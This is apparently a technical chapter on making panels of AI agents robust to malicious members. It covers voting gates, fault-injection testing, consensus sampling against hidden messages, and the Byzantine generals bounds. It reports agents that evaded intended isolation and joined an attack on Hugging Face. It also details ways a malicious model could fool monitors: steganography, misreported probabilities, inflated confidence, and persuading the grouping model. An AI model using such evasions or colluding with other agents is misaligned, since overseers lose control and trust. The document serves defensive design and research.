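Agents can communicate even when their operator intends to isolate them. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared service (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the model-sharing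 site Hugging Face.

The agents were not voters in a gate, so the figure of 700 out of 1,200 cannot be used to estimate how many of seven reviewers would turn. METR studied only agents that had joined the exchange, which most of the tens of thousands of agents never did. Many of those that joined had been given impossible tasks, so they shared a reason to cooperate that code reviewers might not have. METR also had to analyse the records with AI agents that were often unreliable, and the records missed a small part of the activity.

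The incident shows that running agents in separate environments is not enough to make them independent, since more than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. If one member can recruit others, the number of Byzantine members no longer follows the binomial distribution, so the figure of 5 in a million does not apply.

Shared weights may have been another common cause, besides communication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to one internal research model, so many of the agents probably had the same weights. The counts cannot separate the effect of shared weights from the effect of the messages.

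### Testing with scripted adversaries

A fault-injection test deliberately breaks part of a system to see how the rest behaves. To test a gate, the tester replaces some members with scripted adversaries, small programs that vote together. In a yes-or-no vote, the worst script approves every bad proposal and rejects every good one. In a plurality vote, the adversaries should see the honest votes first and then all vote for the most popular wrong answer.

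If a model reads what the members write, nobody knows what a malicious member could write to do the most damage. Xiang and colleagues warned that testing a defence with a weak attack makes it look stronger than it is, and that better attacks have overturned many claims of robustness.

The tester starts with no adversaries and adds one at a time until the number is past the design limit. Suppose that honest members independently err 10% of the time and the tester submits 300 bad proposals to a four-of-seven gate. Typical results would be:

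| Adversaries | Proposals that pass | 95% interval for the false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.7% to 3.8% |
| 2 | 24 | 5.4% to 11.6% |
| 3 | 103 | 29% to 40% |
| 4 | 300 | 98.7% to 100% |

The last row checks the test itself. Four adversaries can pass anything, so if the gate stops even one proposal, the scripts or the vote counter must be faulty. In the other rows, a pass rate much higher than the binomial formula predicts suggests that honest members share mistakes. The tester should repeat the test with good proposals to measure false blocks.

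Most of this needs no extra model calls. The tester can record the honest votes once and recalculate the result for each set of members that the adversaries might replace. With two adversaries among seven members, there are 21 such sets, but 300 proposals still count as 300 trials, not 6,300. Some adversaries should also run against the live gate and try to vote twice, vote late or vote in another member's name.

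At least one test should target all the members at once. For example, the tester could put a harmless false statement, such as a wrong spending limit, into a document that every member reads. If four or more members accept it, one document can defeat the gate. Tests with scripted adversaries cannot reveal this weakness, because the tester decides how many members to replace. A simple check for hidden communication is to give one member a random code word and search for it in the other members' output, although finding nothing does not prove that the members are isolated.

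A gate can pass every trial in a test and still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. A test with no failures in 300 trials therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A gate with a true failure rate of 0.27% would get through 300 trials without a failure 44% of the time, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 1,100 trials without a failure.

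Repeating the same questions can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Thirty questions run ten times each give 300 results, but if each question always gives the same result, the 300 results count as only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

Each of these rates assumes that a given number of members have turned. To estimate the overall risk, the operator multiplies the failure rate for each number of Byzantine members by the assumed chance of having that many, and adds the products. With an honest error rate of 10% and a 2% chance that each member turns, independently of the others, the gate passes 0.50% of bad proposals. If a tenth of that 2% comes from events that turn all seven members, it passes 0.68%. The tester can measure the failure rates, but the 2% and the tenth are assumptions, which the operator should report with the results.

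## Voting on open-ended outputs

A gate that counts approvals can simply add up the yes votes, but when each member writes its own answer, the gate needs a rule for which answers count as the same. A rule that is too strict splits honest votes. If five honest members out of seven name the same delivery date, but two write it one way, two another way and one a third way, a gate with K = 3 abstains even though five members agree. A rule that is too loose groups a malicious output with harmless ones, so honest votes help to release it.

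### The consistent comparison problem

Engineers met this difficulty in N-version programming, where a voter compares the outputs of separately written programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that correct programs can produce completely different outputs even when a task seems to have only one right answer. This can happen whenever a program compares numbers of limited precision and acts on the result.

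Suppose a controller must open a valve if the pressure exceeds 100 units. Two correct programs add up the same sensor readings in a different order and round slightly differently, so one gets 99.9999 and keeps the valve shut, while the other gets 100.0001 and opens it. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that a voting system may fail to reach consensus even when none of its programs fails. Rounding to whole numbers before the comparison only moves the boundary to 100.5, because 100.4999 becomes 100 and 100.5001 becomes 101.

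Language models have the same problem with much larger differences. Seven members may value an insurance claim at between $9,900 and $10,100, then apply a rule that sends claims above $10,000 to a human. Some will vote to pay and others to escalate, even though their valuations nearly agree. The operator can avoid this by having members submit their valuations instead of decisions. The gate then takes the median and applies the $10,000 rule once. This doesn't work for a vaguer threshold, such as whether a code change is "too risky", because there is no number to collect.

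When a vote finds no agreement, the system can also fall back on an acceptance test of the outputs, as in the consensus recovery block discussed in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1991). The test is then the only protection, since a malicious output only has to pass it to be accepted.

### Exact matches and medians

The strictest practical rule is to convert every answer to a standard form and then require an exact match. The gate might remove spaces, write all dates in one format and turn "$1,200.00" into 1200. Honest votes still split when the normaliser misses a variant, such as "Paris, France" for "Paris". Normalising too much is more dangerous. A normaliser that removes spaces could count a command that deletes one folder and a command that deletes the whole disk as the same answer, because on many computers the two can differ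 by a single space.

The gate should release only what it compared. Suppose five members answer 1200, and one of them adds a link to a malicious website. If the gate compares only the numbers but releases that member's full reply, it releases a link that no other member voted for.

On short answers, requiring more agreement can make a gate more accurate. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was right 95.6% of the time when it answered every problem in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When it answered only if all four models agreed, it answered 85% of the problems and got 99.5% of those right. On AIME-2024, a harder contest, the four models agreed on ten of the 30 problems and got all ten right, but a sample that small is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 74%.

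Unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, both sets of multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice answers are easy to match, even when they are wrong. For example, two programs that can only answer yes or no always agree when both are wrong. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) separated agreement from correctness for this reason.

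Estimates and measurements seldom match exactly, so the gate can release their median, which stays within the range of the honest numbers as long as most members are honest. In systems without a trusted gate, a similar goal is called approximate agreement. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang's survey of such methods gives the example of networks that combine prices from unreliable sources into one value for blockchain programs.

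However, the honest members' answers can span a wide range. Suppose three honest members price an order without tax at $100, $101 and $102, and two include tax and get $120 and $121. Two Byzantine members can push the median up to $120 by naming high prices, or down to $101 by naming low ones, and so decide whether the price includes tax. The gate can limit this by abstaining unless at least K answers lie close to the median. With K = 5, the gate would not release $120, because at most four answers could be near it.

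Taking the median of each number separately can also fail when the numbers only make sense in combination. Suppose one honest member recommends 600 mg of a drug once a day, another recommends 200 mg three times a day, and a Byzantine member recommends 600 mg three times a day. The median dose is 600 mg and the median frequency is three times a day, so the gate releases 1,800 mg a day, three times what either honest member recommended. The median of the daily totals would have been 600 mg.

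### Grouping by meaning

For longer text, the operator can use a model to decide which outputs mean the same thing. The model may be a language model that compares answers in pairs, or an encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) showed how much agreement an exact match can miss, although they combined models token by token instead of counting votes on finished outputs. They trained two models to end every answer with a joke, which one model introduced with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". To combine the models, they gave each possible next token the lower of its two probabilities, then rescaled the results to sum to one. Only 5 of 128 combined answers ended with either label.

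They then had each model propose several short continuations and used an encoder to find similar ones, so that each model's proposals could count as support for the other's wording. This raised the count to 111 of 128. The case was easy because the two labels were near-synonyms and the matching used standardised labels. Narang and colleagues caution that in richer settings, the choice of encoder determines which differences count as agreement.

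How the gate groups outputs also determines what an attacker can get through. An encoder will probably treat two payment instructions as equivalent if they differ only by one digit in the account number. If a language model does the grouping, an attacker can add a sentence telling it that the answers match. If the gate adds an output to a group whenever it resembles any one output already there, a Byzantine member can link the honest answer to a malicious one by writing an answer halfway between them. Requiring every pair in a group to match prevents this, but splits more honest votes.

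Even when the grouping is right, the gate has to choose one text to release. If two of the five texts in a group come from Byzantine members and the gate picks one at random, it has a 40% chance of releasing a Byzantine member's text. Picking the best-written text may be worse, since an attacker can try to write the best one. A safer procedure uses the groups only to find a candidate, then holds an approval vote on the exact text the gate would release.

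### Programs and actions

Programs that do the same job rarely have the same text, so the gate can run them on shared test inputs and group those whose outputs match. Honest programs can end up in different groups when the task leaves something open, such as the order of a list or the treatment of an empty file. A malicious program can pass by matching the honest ones on every test while behaving differently on other inputs. If a program misbehaves on one input in 10,000, a set of 1,000 random tests has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Random tests will almost never trigger a back door that responds to a single secret input. The operator should at least choose the test inputs after the members have submitted their programs, so that a Byzantine member can't tailor its program to them.

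A better solution is to keep all the programs and take a vote among their outputs on every run, as in N-version programming. A program with a back door has only one vote, even when someone triggers the back door. Running seven ordinary programs usually costs little compared with the model calls that wrote them. If the operator can use only one program, as with a change to existing code, the members have to review its code.

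When members propose actions, the gate can ignore their explanations and compare only the actions, such as a call to a refund tool with an order number and an amount. Honest members' votes can still split when several actions serve the same purpose. For example, after a faulty update, three members may vote to restart the server and two to undo the update, although either would be safe.

Malicious actions get through if the gate compares too little. If it compares only tool names, a payment to a supplier matches a payment to an attacker. The gate should compare every argument that affects the outcome and build the call itself from the agreed values. Free text inside an action, such as the body of an email, needs its own matching rule. The gate must also make sure that nothing changes after the vote. For example, a Byzantine member could edit a script after five members approve running it.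 The gate can guard against this by including a hash of the script in the action that members approve.

### Consensus sampling

Comparing outputs doesn't help if nobody can see the harmful part. A model can use steganography to hide a message in ordinary-looking text or images, and with some methods, inspecting the output provably cannot reveal the message. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a gate that compares the models' output probabilities instead.

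A language model can compute the probability that it would have written any given text, including another model's, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to successive tokens. Suppose one model writes a text that a second model would have written with about the same probability. If the second model is safe, releasing the text adds little risk even if the first is malicious, because the second might well have produced the same text.

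The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In the earlier notation, k is N and s is N − f. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a candidate.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models would have written that candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these numbers, divided by the mean of all k.
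4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose three models give a candidate probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.01, and s = 2. The two smallest probabilities average 0.13 and all three average 0.187, so the algorithm accepts the candidate with probability 0.13/0.187, or about 70%. The algorithm does not let one model's low probability block a candidate, because that model may be the malicious one.

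A malicious model might give its own candidate a probability of 0.9 while the other two models each give it one in a million. The two smallest probabilities average one in a million and all three average 0.3, so the algorithm accepts this candidate about three times in a million. Whole texts have far smaller probabilities than these, but the chance of acceptance depends only on the ratios between them.

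### The bounds on risk and abstention

Let U be any set of unsafe outputs, and let a model's risk be its probability of producing an output in U. Let g(y) be the mean of the s smallest probabilities that the models give to an output y.

In each round, the algorithm draws y with a probability equal to the mean of all k, then accepts it with probability g(y) divided by that same mean. The mean cancels, so a round releases y with probability g(y). The s smallest numbers have a mean no greater than that of any other s numbers, so g(y) is at most the mean probability that the s safest models give to y. Adding up over all y in U shows that one round releases an unsafe output with a probability no greater than the mean risk of the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so

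risk ≤ R × (mean risk of the s safest models)

The proof holds for every possible set U, so nobody has to define or recognise unsafe outputs. It also holds however the malicious models distribute their probabilities. But the bound is useful only if the safe models' risk is well below 1/R. With R = 10 and a mean risk of one in a million among the safe models, the gate's risk is at most one in 100,000. If their mean risk is 5%, the bound is 50%.

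A gate that always abstained would also meet this bound, so the algorithm's abstention rate matters. Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outputs, which is the probability that a round releases an output. The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R.

Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never write the same thing.

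When two of three models are safe, the second-lowest probability for any output is at least the lower of the two safe models' probabilities, because the malicious model can supply only one of the two lowest. The mean of the two lowest is at least half the second-lowest, so Z is at least half the safe models' overlap. If that overlap is 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, and the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which is about 35% for R = 10 and 4% for R = 30.

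In general, the abstention rate is at most (1 − Δ/s)^R, where Δ is the largest overlap shared by any k − s + 1 of the safe models. This bound requires a safe majority, just as a vote requires N ≥ 2f + 1. Without one, the risk bound still holds, but the malicious models can force the gate to abstain by putting all their probability on outputs that no safe model would write.

Raising R allows more rounds, which reduces abstention but increases risk up to a limit. Each further round takes place only if no candidate was accepted in the earlier ones, so the total risk never exceeds 1/Z times the mean risk of the s safest models, or ten times that mean at Z = 0.1. Kalai and colleagues also proved that no rule that always releases an output can guarantee a factor lower than 1/Z, and that the only such rule that achieves 1/Z is to keep drawing until a candidate is accepted.

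### Images with a hidden message

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts, such as "a horse running through a meadow". Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images token by token. The third source used the same model but hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each image. The images looked normal, yet a decoder recovered the number from all 150 that this source made. With s = 2, the results were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

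| Method | Abstained | Released a hidden number | Abstention that the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random source | 0% (0 to 12) | 33% (17 to 53) | 0% |
| R = 1 | 37% (20 to 56) | 0% (0 to 12) | 50% |
| R = 2 | 23% (10 to 42) | 0% (0 to 12) | 25% |
| R = 3 | 10% (2 to 27) | 0% (0 to 12) | 12.5% |
| R = 4 | 0% (0 to 12) | 0% (0 to 12) | 6.3% |

The 33% follows from the design, because one of the three sources hid a number. The last column assumes Z is one half, which follows from how the sources were built. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The third source gave its own image a probability of one and images off its path zero. The algorithm therefore draws an ordinary image two-thirds of the time and accepts it three-quarters of the time.

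All four predictions fall within the measured intervals, so the experiment confirms that the algorithm works on real images as calculated. But it does not measure how much two different models would overlap, and Kalai and colleagues describe it as a sanity check.

They also simulated sources that produce 64-bit strings, with one source hiding messages of different lengths. The algorithm could do little against a one-bit message, since a safe source produces any given bit half the time by chance. It suppressed longer messages much more strongly.

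### Limits of consensus sampling

Low overlap is the main obstacle, because two models may mean the same thing and still choose different words. If they overlapped by 99% on each token and the differences accumulated independently, their overlap would be below 1% after 500 tokens. Real differences may accumulate more slowly, because a model tends to continue the style of punctuation already in the text. Even so, Kalai and colleagues cite experiments that found very little overlap between models trained by the same method.

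Too little overlap is less of a problem for constrained outputs, such as chemical formulas, and for a yes-or-no decision, overlap means agreement. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest having large models write short hints for a small model, which produces the output. The candidates would overlap more because they all come from the small model, and the operator may trust that model not to hide anything of its own.

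The gate also needs every model's probabilities, including for text that the model didn't write. Some services return only a short list of the most likely next tokens. When Narang and colleagues applied their lowest-probability rule to such lists from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Kimi K2.6, the rule often abstained because the lists had no token in common. An answer's probability is also harder to compute for models that reason at length first, because it depends on every line of reasoning that could have led to that answer.

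The reported probabilities must also be accurate. Suppose the malicious model always writes its harmful output but reports a probability of zero for it, while the other two models each report one in a million. The two smallest reported probabilities average half a millionth and all three average two-thirds of a millionth, so the algorithm accepts the output 75% of the time. The operator therefore has to compute the probabilities from the models' weights or trust the service that reports them.

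Hidden messages can still leak slowly over many calls. Kalai and colleagues showed that the algorithm behaves as if the safe models had written R candidates and the malicious ones could only influence which of them, if any, was released. That choice has R + 1 possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits for R = 4. Leaking the 67-bit number in the image experiment would then take at least 29 calls. That may be enough protection for a single report, but not for a service that handles thousands of requests a day.

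A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) defeats the algorithm if it works on all the models, because then even the "safe" models are unsafe on that prompt. The algorithm works better against backdoors, because an attacker has to plant the same one in more than k − s models. A common-cause compromise could do that in one step, however.

### Agreement on each token

Narang and colleagues tested consensus sampling on two models that both ended their answers with a joke but began them with different unwanted prefixes, "Eagle:" or "Topaz:". The method abstained on all 64 requests, even with up to 64 attempts at each. The researchers had assumed that only one of the two models was safe, so an answer needed a reasonable probability under both models to be accepted, and neither model would write the other's prefix.

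Their token-by-token rule kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers and released neither prefix. The rule could drop the disputed opening and keep the rest, whereas consensus sampling must accept or reject the whole answer.

This rule rarely abstains because it rescales the probabilities at each step, but rescaling weakens the guarantee. If two models overlap by 90% on the next token, rescaling can raise a token's probability to 1/0.9 times what the safe model gave it. Over 100 such steps, the probability of a harmful text could become almost 38,000 times as high as under the safe model. With consensus sampling, this factor is never more than R.

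Narang and colleagues also tried a rule similar to a three-of-four gate, which gives each token the third-highest of four models' probabilities. When only three of the four models had learned to tell jokes, this rule kept the joke in 104 of 128 answers, while a rule that required all four to agree kept it in none. They then trained some of the models to give bad medical advice. Out of 80 answers, the three-of-four rule produced 1 bad answer with one such model, 13 with two and 36 with three.

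A three-of-four vote on whole answers would have withstood two malicious models if the benign models had made no mistakes. The 13 bad answers may have occurred because a benign model can assign a reasonable probability to each next word even when the finished advice is harmful.

### What it costs to remove abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling (RCS), which always releases an output. RCS runs the same R rounds but records the rejected candidates. If it rejects all R, it shortlists the s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all R if R is smaller than s. For each shortlisted candidate, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, then releases the candidate with the largest sum.

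The paper's proof gives a risk of at most

R × (mean risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the probability that a candidate released after R rejections is unsafe. It treats the added term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks quickly as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is also the abstention rate of consensus sampling. If it is negligible, there is hardly any abstention to remove, and if abstention is common, the added risk can be large.

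In the image experiment, consensus sampling with R = 4 should abstain on 6.3% of requests, and RCS then has to choose among four rejected images. The algorithm rejects almost every image with a hidden number but only a quarter of the ordinary ones, so on average two-thirds of the rejected images contain a number. If at least three of the four contain one, one of them makes the shortlist of two, and it wins because its own source gave it a probability of one. This happens in 59% of abstentions, so RCS would release a hidden number on about 3.7% of requests, while consensus sampling would release almost none.

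Drawing more candidates would work much better. With R = 20, consensus sampling would abstain less than once in a million requests, and its risk would still be at most twice the mean risk of the two safest sources.

If the safe models have no overlap, more draws don't help, and RCS is dangerous. With three models, s = 2 and R = 2, every acceptance probability is zero. If the malicious model gives a single output a probability of one, RCS releases that output whenever either of the two draws produces it, which happens 56% of the time. Picking a model at random would release it 33% of the time, and consensus sampling would always abstain.

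*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* nevertheless reports that RCS raised the "safe rate" about fivefold in simulations. The safe rate is the share of requests that end with a response from a safe model, so every abstention lowers it. Subtracting the safe responses and the abstentions from 100% gives the share of requests that ended with a malicious model's response:

| Simulation | Method | Safe model's response | Abstained | Malicious model's response |
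|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Malicious minority | RCS | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Colluding models | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding models | RCS | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

In both simulations, RCS released about twice as many responses from malicious models. It also released far more from safe models, so a released response was more likely to come from a safe model. These figures don't test the risk bound directly, because they measure which models the responses came from rather than whether the responses were harmful, and because the malicious models were simulated by altering the safe models' probabilities.

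Whether it is worth replacing abstentions with responses depends on the task. With a malicious minority, RCS replaced every 100 abstentions with about 87 responses from safe models and 13 from malicious ones. If abstaining does no harm, this is worthwhile only when a malicious response does less than about seven times as much harm as a safe response does good. With colluding models, the limit is about four times. That risk might be acceptable for a service that suggests film titles, but a gate that guards against back doors in payment software should abstain.

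## When members exchange messages or no gate is trusted

A gate can withstand f Byzantine members out of 2f + 1 because every member sends one vote to one counter. Some groups have no counter that everyone trusts. Suppose three companies share a payment network, and each runs one AI agent and keeps its own copy of the accounts. They agree to pay an invoice if at least two of the three agents approve it. Company A's agent approves and company B's rejects. Company C's agent is Byzantine and equivocates by telling A that it approves and B that it rejects. A counts two approvals and records the payment, while B counts two rejections and does not. The two honest companies now have different accounts, although both followed the rule.

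Even when the gate is trusted, a Byzantine member that exchanges messages with other members can influence more than its own vote, because they may change their votes after reading its arguments.

### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem of equivocation to the case of a single sender. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. In the payment network, each agent takes a turn as commander and sends its vote as the order.

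With only two lieutenants, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 must then attack.
- The commander is the traitor and sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

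Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives "retreat" from the commander must retreat, whatever the other lieutenant tells him. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

Lamport and colleagues warned readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, and referred them to their 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.

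The same limit applies to larger groups. Suppose some method let six generals withstand two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the method would let three generals withstand one traitor. That is impossible, so no such method exists. In general, the argument shows that withstanding f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 members.

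Approximate agreement is no easier than exact agreement. If three generals could agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes, they could use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", and solve the original problem with one more question between the lieutenants. Agents that only need to agree on a price to within a dollar therefore still need 3f + 1 members.

### How four generals withstand one traitor

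With three lieutenants, the following procedure works:

1. The commander sends his order to each lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he received.
3. Each lieutenant obeys the majority of the three values he now has, or retreats if there is no majority.

If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant gets the right order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, and these two outvote the traitor's false report. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and truthfully report the orders they received. Even if he sent three different orders, every lieutenant ends up with the same three values and makes the same decision.

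To hold a vote, each of the four members runs this procedure once with its own vote as the order. All honest members then have the same list of votes, so they get the same result if they count in the same way. A Byzantine member can still vote for the wrong side, but it can no longer get honest members to record different votes for it.

To withstand more traitors, each lieutenant passes on what he received by acting as the commander in a smaller version of the procedure. The number of messages needed to distribute one vote grows quickly, from 9 among four members with f = 1 to 156 among seven with f = 2 and 3,609 among ten with f = 3. However, ordinary programs can relay the votes without calling a language model.

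The procedure assumes that messages arrive unchanged, that missing messages can be detected, and that recipients know who sent each message. The last assumption can easily fail with language models. If the operator pastes all the messages into one prompt, a Byzantine agent can write a line that looks like a message from another agent. The software that delivers the messages should therefore label each sender in a way that agents cannot imitate.

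Members must also be able to reach each other. In a group of exactly 3f + 1 members, Lamport and colleagues' procedure requires a direct connection between every pair. If all messages between two honest members pass through Byzantine members, no procedure can guarantee that the two will agree.

Members can agree on a false value. Lamport and colleagues noted that if a faulty radar supplies a meaningless reading, their algorithm ensures only that every processor uses the same reading. Likewise, if most members vote to pay a fraudulent invoice, having 3f + 1 members ensures only that every honest company pays it.

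### Overlapping groups of voters

Another derivation of the 3f + 1 bound also shows how to choose K. Suppose each company acts as soon as it receives K matching votes. The danger is that one company collects K votes to pay while another collects K votes to refuse.

Two groups of K voters drawn from N members have at least 2K − N members in common. An honest member sends everyone the same vote, so it cannot belong to both groups. If more than f members would have to be in both, at least one of them would be honest, so the two groups cannot both exist. The condition for safety is therefore

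2K − N > f

As with a trusted gate, K can be at most N − f, because Byzantine members may stay silent. Substituting this largest value for K gives N − 2f > f, so N must be at least 3f + 1.

| N | f | K with a trusted gate | K when each party counts for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | none |
| 7 | 1 | 2 to 6 | 5 or 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | none |
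| 10 | 3 | 4 to 7 | 7 |

With seven members and f = 2, any two groups of five share at least three members, so at least one shared member is honest. Two groups of four might share only one member, and if that member is Byzantine, it can supply the fourth vote to both groups.

The safety condition is K > (N + f)/2, the same threshold used earlier to guarantee support from most honest members. Two different answers cannot both have that support.

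Overlap prevents honest companies from acting on different answers, but it does not ensure that they all act. A Byzantine agent could send its vote only to A, which then has the five votes it needs while B has only four. If the honest members disagree, every answer may fall short of five votes. Complete agreement protocols handle these cases with further rounds of messages.

### What signatures change

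A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and detect any alteration. With signatures, three generals can withstand one traitor. Suppose the commander signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2, and each lieutenant forwards his order to the other. Each lieutenant then has two contradictory orders that only the commander could have signed, so both know he is a traitor and can follow a rule they fixed in advance, such as retreating. A lying lieutenant can no longer invent an order, because he cannot forge the commander's signature.

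Lamport and colleagues proved that signed messages solve the generals' problem for any number of traitors, f. Each lieutenant adds his signature to an order before passing it on, and orders circulate for f + 1 rounds. An order with f + 1 signatures must have at least one from a loyal general, who will already have sent it to everyone else.

A vote still needs an honest majority, so with signatures the group needs 2f + 1 members instead of 3f + 1, the same number as with a trusted gate. In the payment network, A and B would discover that C's agent had signed both an approval and a rejection. They could discard its vote, see that one approval and one rejection remained, and both decline to pay.

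This works only if A and B compare messages before they act. If A pays as soon as it has two signed approvals, it may learn of the signed rejection too late. They therefore need a deadline by which every honest message is sure to arrive. If delays have no known limit, a company has to act on the votes it has, so the overlap condition applies and the group again needs 3f + 1 members.

A valid signature on a vote also doesn't show that the model behind it is honest, because the software around an agent will usually sign whatever the model writes, even if the model has been hijacked.

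### Agreement by conversation

These algorithms rely on programs that follow a fixed procedure. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models can agree just by talking. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when at least two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all honest agents held the same number and it was any one of their starting numbers.

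The agents ran on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without a malicious agent succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16, and most failures were timeouts.

In runs where every agent was honest, warning the agents that some might be malicious lowered the success rate. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs without the warning and 59.1% with it.

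If no agent is malicious, a few lines of ordinary code would win this game every time. Every agent receives the same proposals, so they could all adopt the lowest number from the first round. When several parties must act on the same result, it is therefore better to have models cast the votes and use a conventional protocol to reach agreement.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running the larger model, with 25 runs for each number. Success collapsed with even one Byzantine agent. Groups with up to three were large enough to satisfy the 3f + 1 bound, but the bound only guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, and these agents were not running one.

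The Byzantine agents rarely got a group to settle on an invalid result. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that such agents mainly prevent agreement and seldom corrupt it. But the researchers told the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement and to count a timeout as a win, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who wants a particular result. They also told the honest agents that all agents had to propose the same number to win. An honest agent that took this literally would never vote to stop while a Byzantine agent held out.

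The attack was weak in other ways. The Byzantine agents had to send the same message to everyone, so they could not equivocate, and Berdoz and colleagues tested only one attack strategy. Larger models might also do better, given how much the two Qwen3 models differed.

### The claim that agents withstand six malicious members out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven language-model agents kept giving right answers when six were malicious, well beyond the classical limit of two.

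In Zheng and colleagues' first experiment, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the "malicious" ones were GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. The weaker model received the same prompts as the honest agent, with no instruction to lie. For each task, the researchers chose ten questions that the stronger model answered well and the weaker one answered badly. The agents answered, saw their neighbours' answers and revised their own.

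Still, 63% to 71% of all the initial answers to the mathematics questions were right. Even if the honest agent got all ten right, at least 57% of the malicious agents' answers must have been right, so the attack was weak.

On ten safety questions, the group's accuracy depended heavily on which agents could talk to each other. It answered nine correctly when the honest agent was at the centre of a star-shaped network, but only one when a malicious agent was there.

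Zheng and colleagues then designed a voting method called CP-WBFT, which weights answers by confidence. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. To measure confidence, they asked the model for a number between 0 and 1. They also trained a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while answering) to predict whether its answer was right.

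The honest agent was now Llama 3.1 8B, and the six malicious ones were Llama 3 8B. Exactly one-seventh of the initial answers were right, as would happen if the honest agent was always right and the others always wrong. With the classifier, the group chose the right answer to all ten questions in each task, in every network. With stated confidence, it got nine or ten of the mathematics questions right, but only two to four of the safety questions.

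These results do not contradict the 3f + 1 theorem, because the theorem covers the worst that f members can do and the faulty members in these tests behaved much better than that. The generals also can learn what the commander said only through messages, whereas one competent honest agent could answer the mathematics questions without listening to anyone. With six traitors among seven generals, the one loyal general has no other loyal general to agree with, and Lamport and colleagues called the problem vacuous in that case.

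The agents also did not always reach agreement under CP-WBFT. In the star-shaped network with a malicious centre, only two of the seven agents ended with the right answer, even when the method chose it every time.

### When malicious members lie about their confidence

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, published in May 2026, objects to CP-WBFT on the grounds that a malicious agent can claim to be certain. CP-WBFT's published rule averages confidence instead of adding it up, so one agent that claims 1.0 beats six honest agents that each report 0.95. The method may not withstand even one Byzantine member that lies this way.

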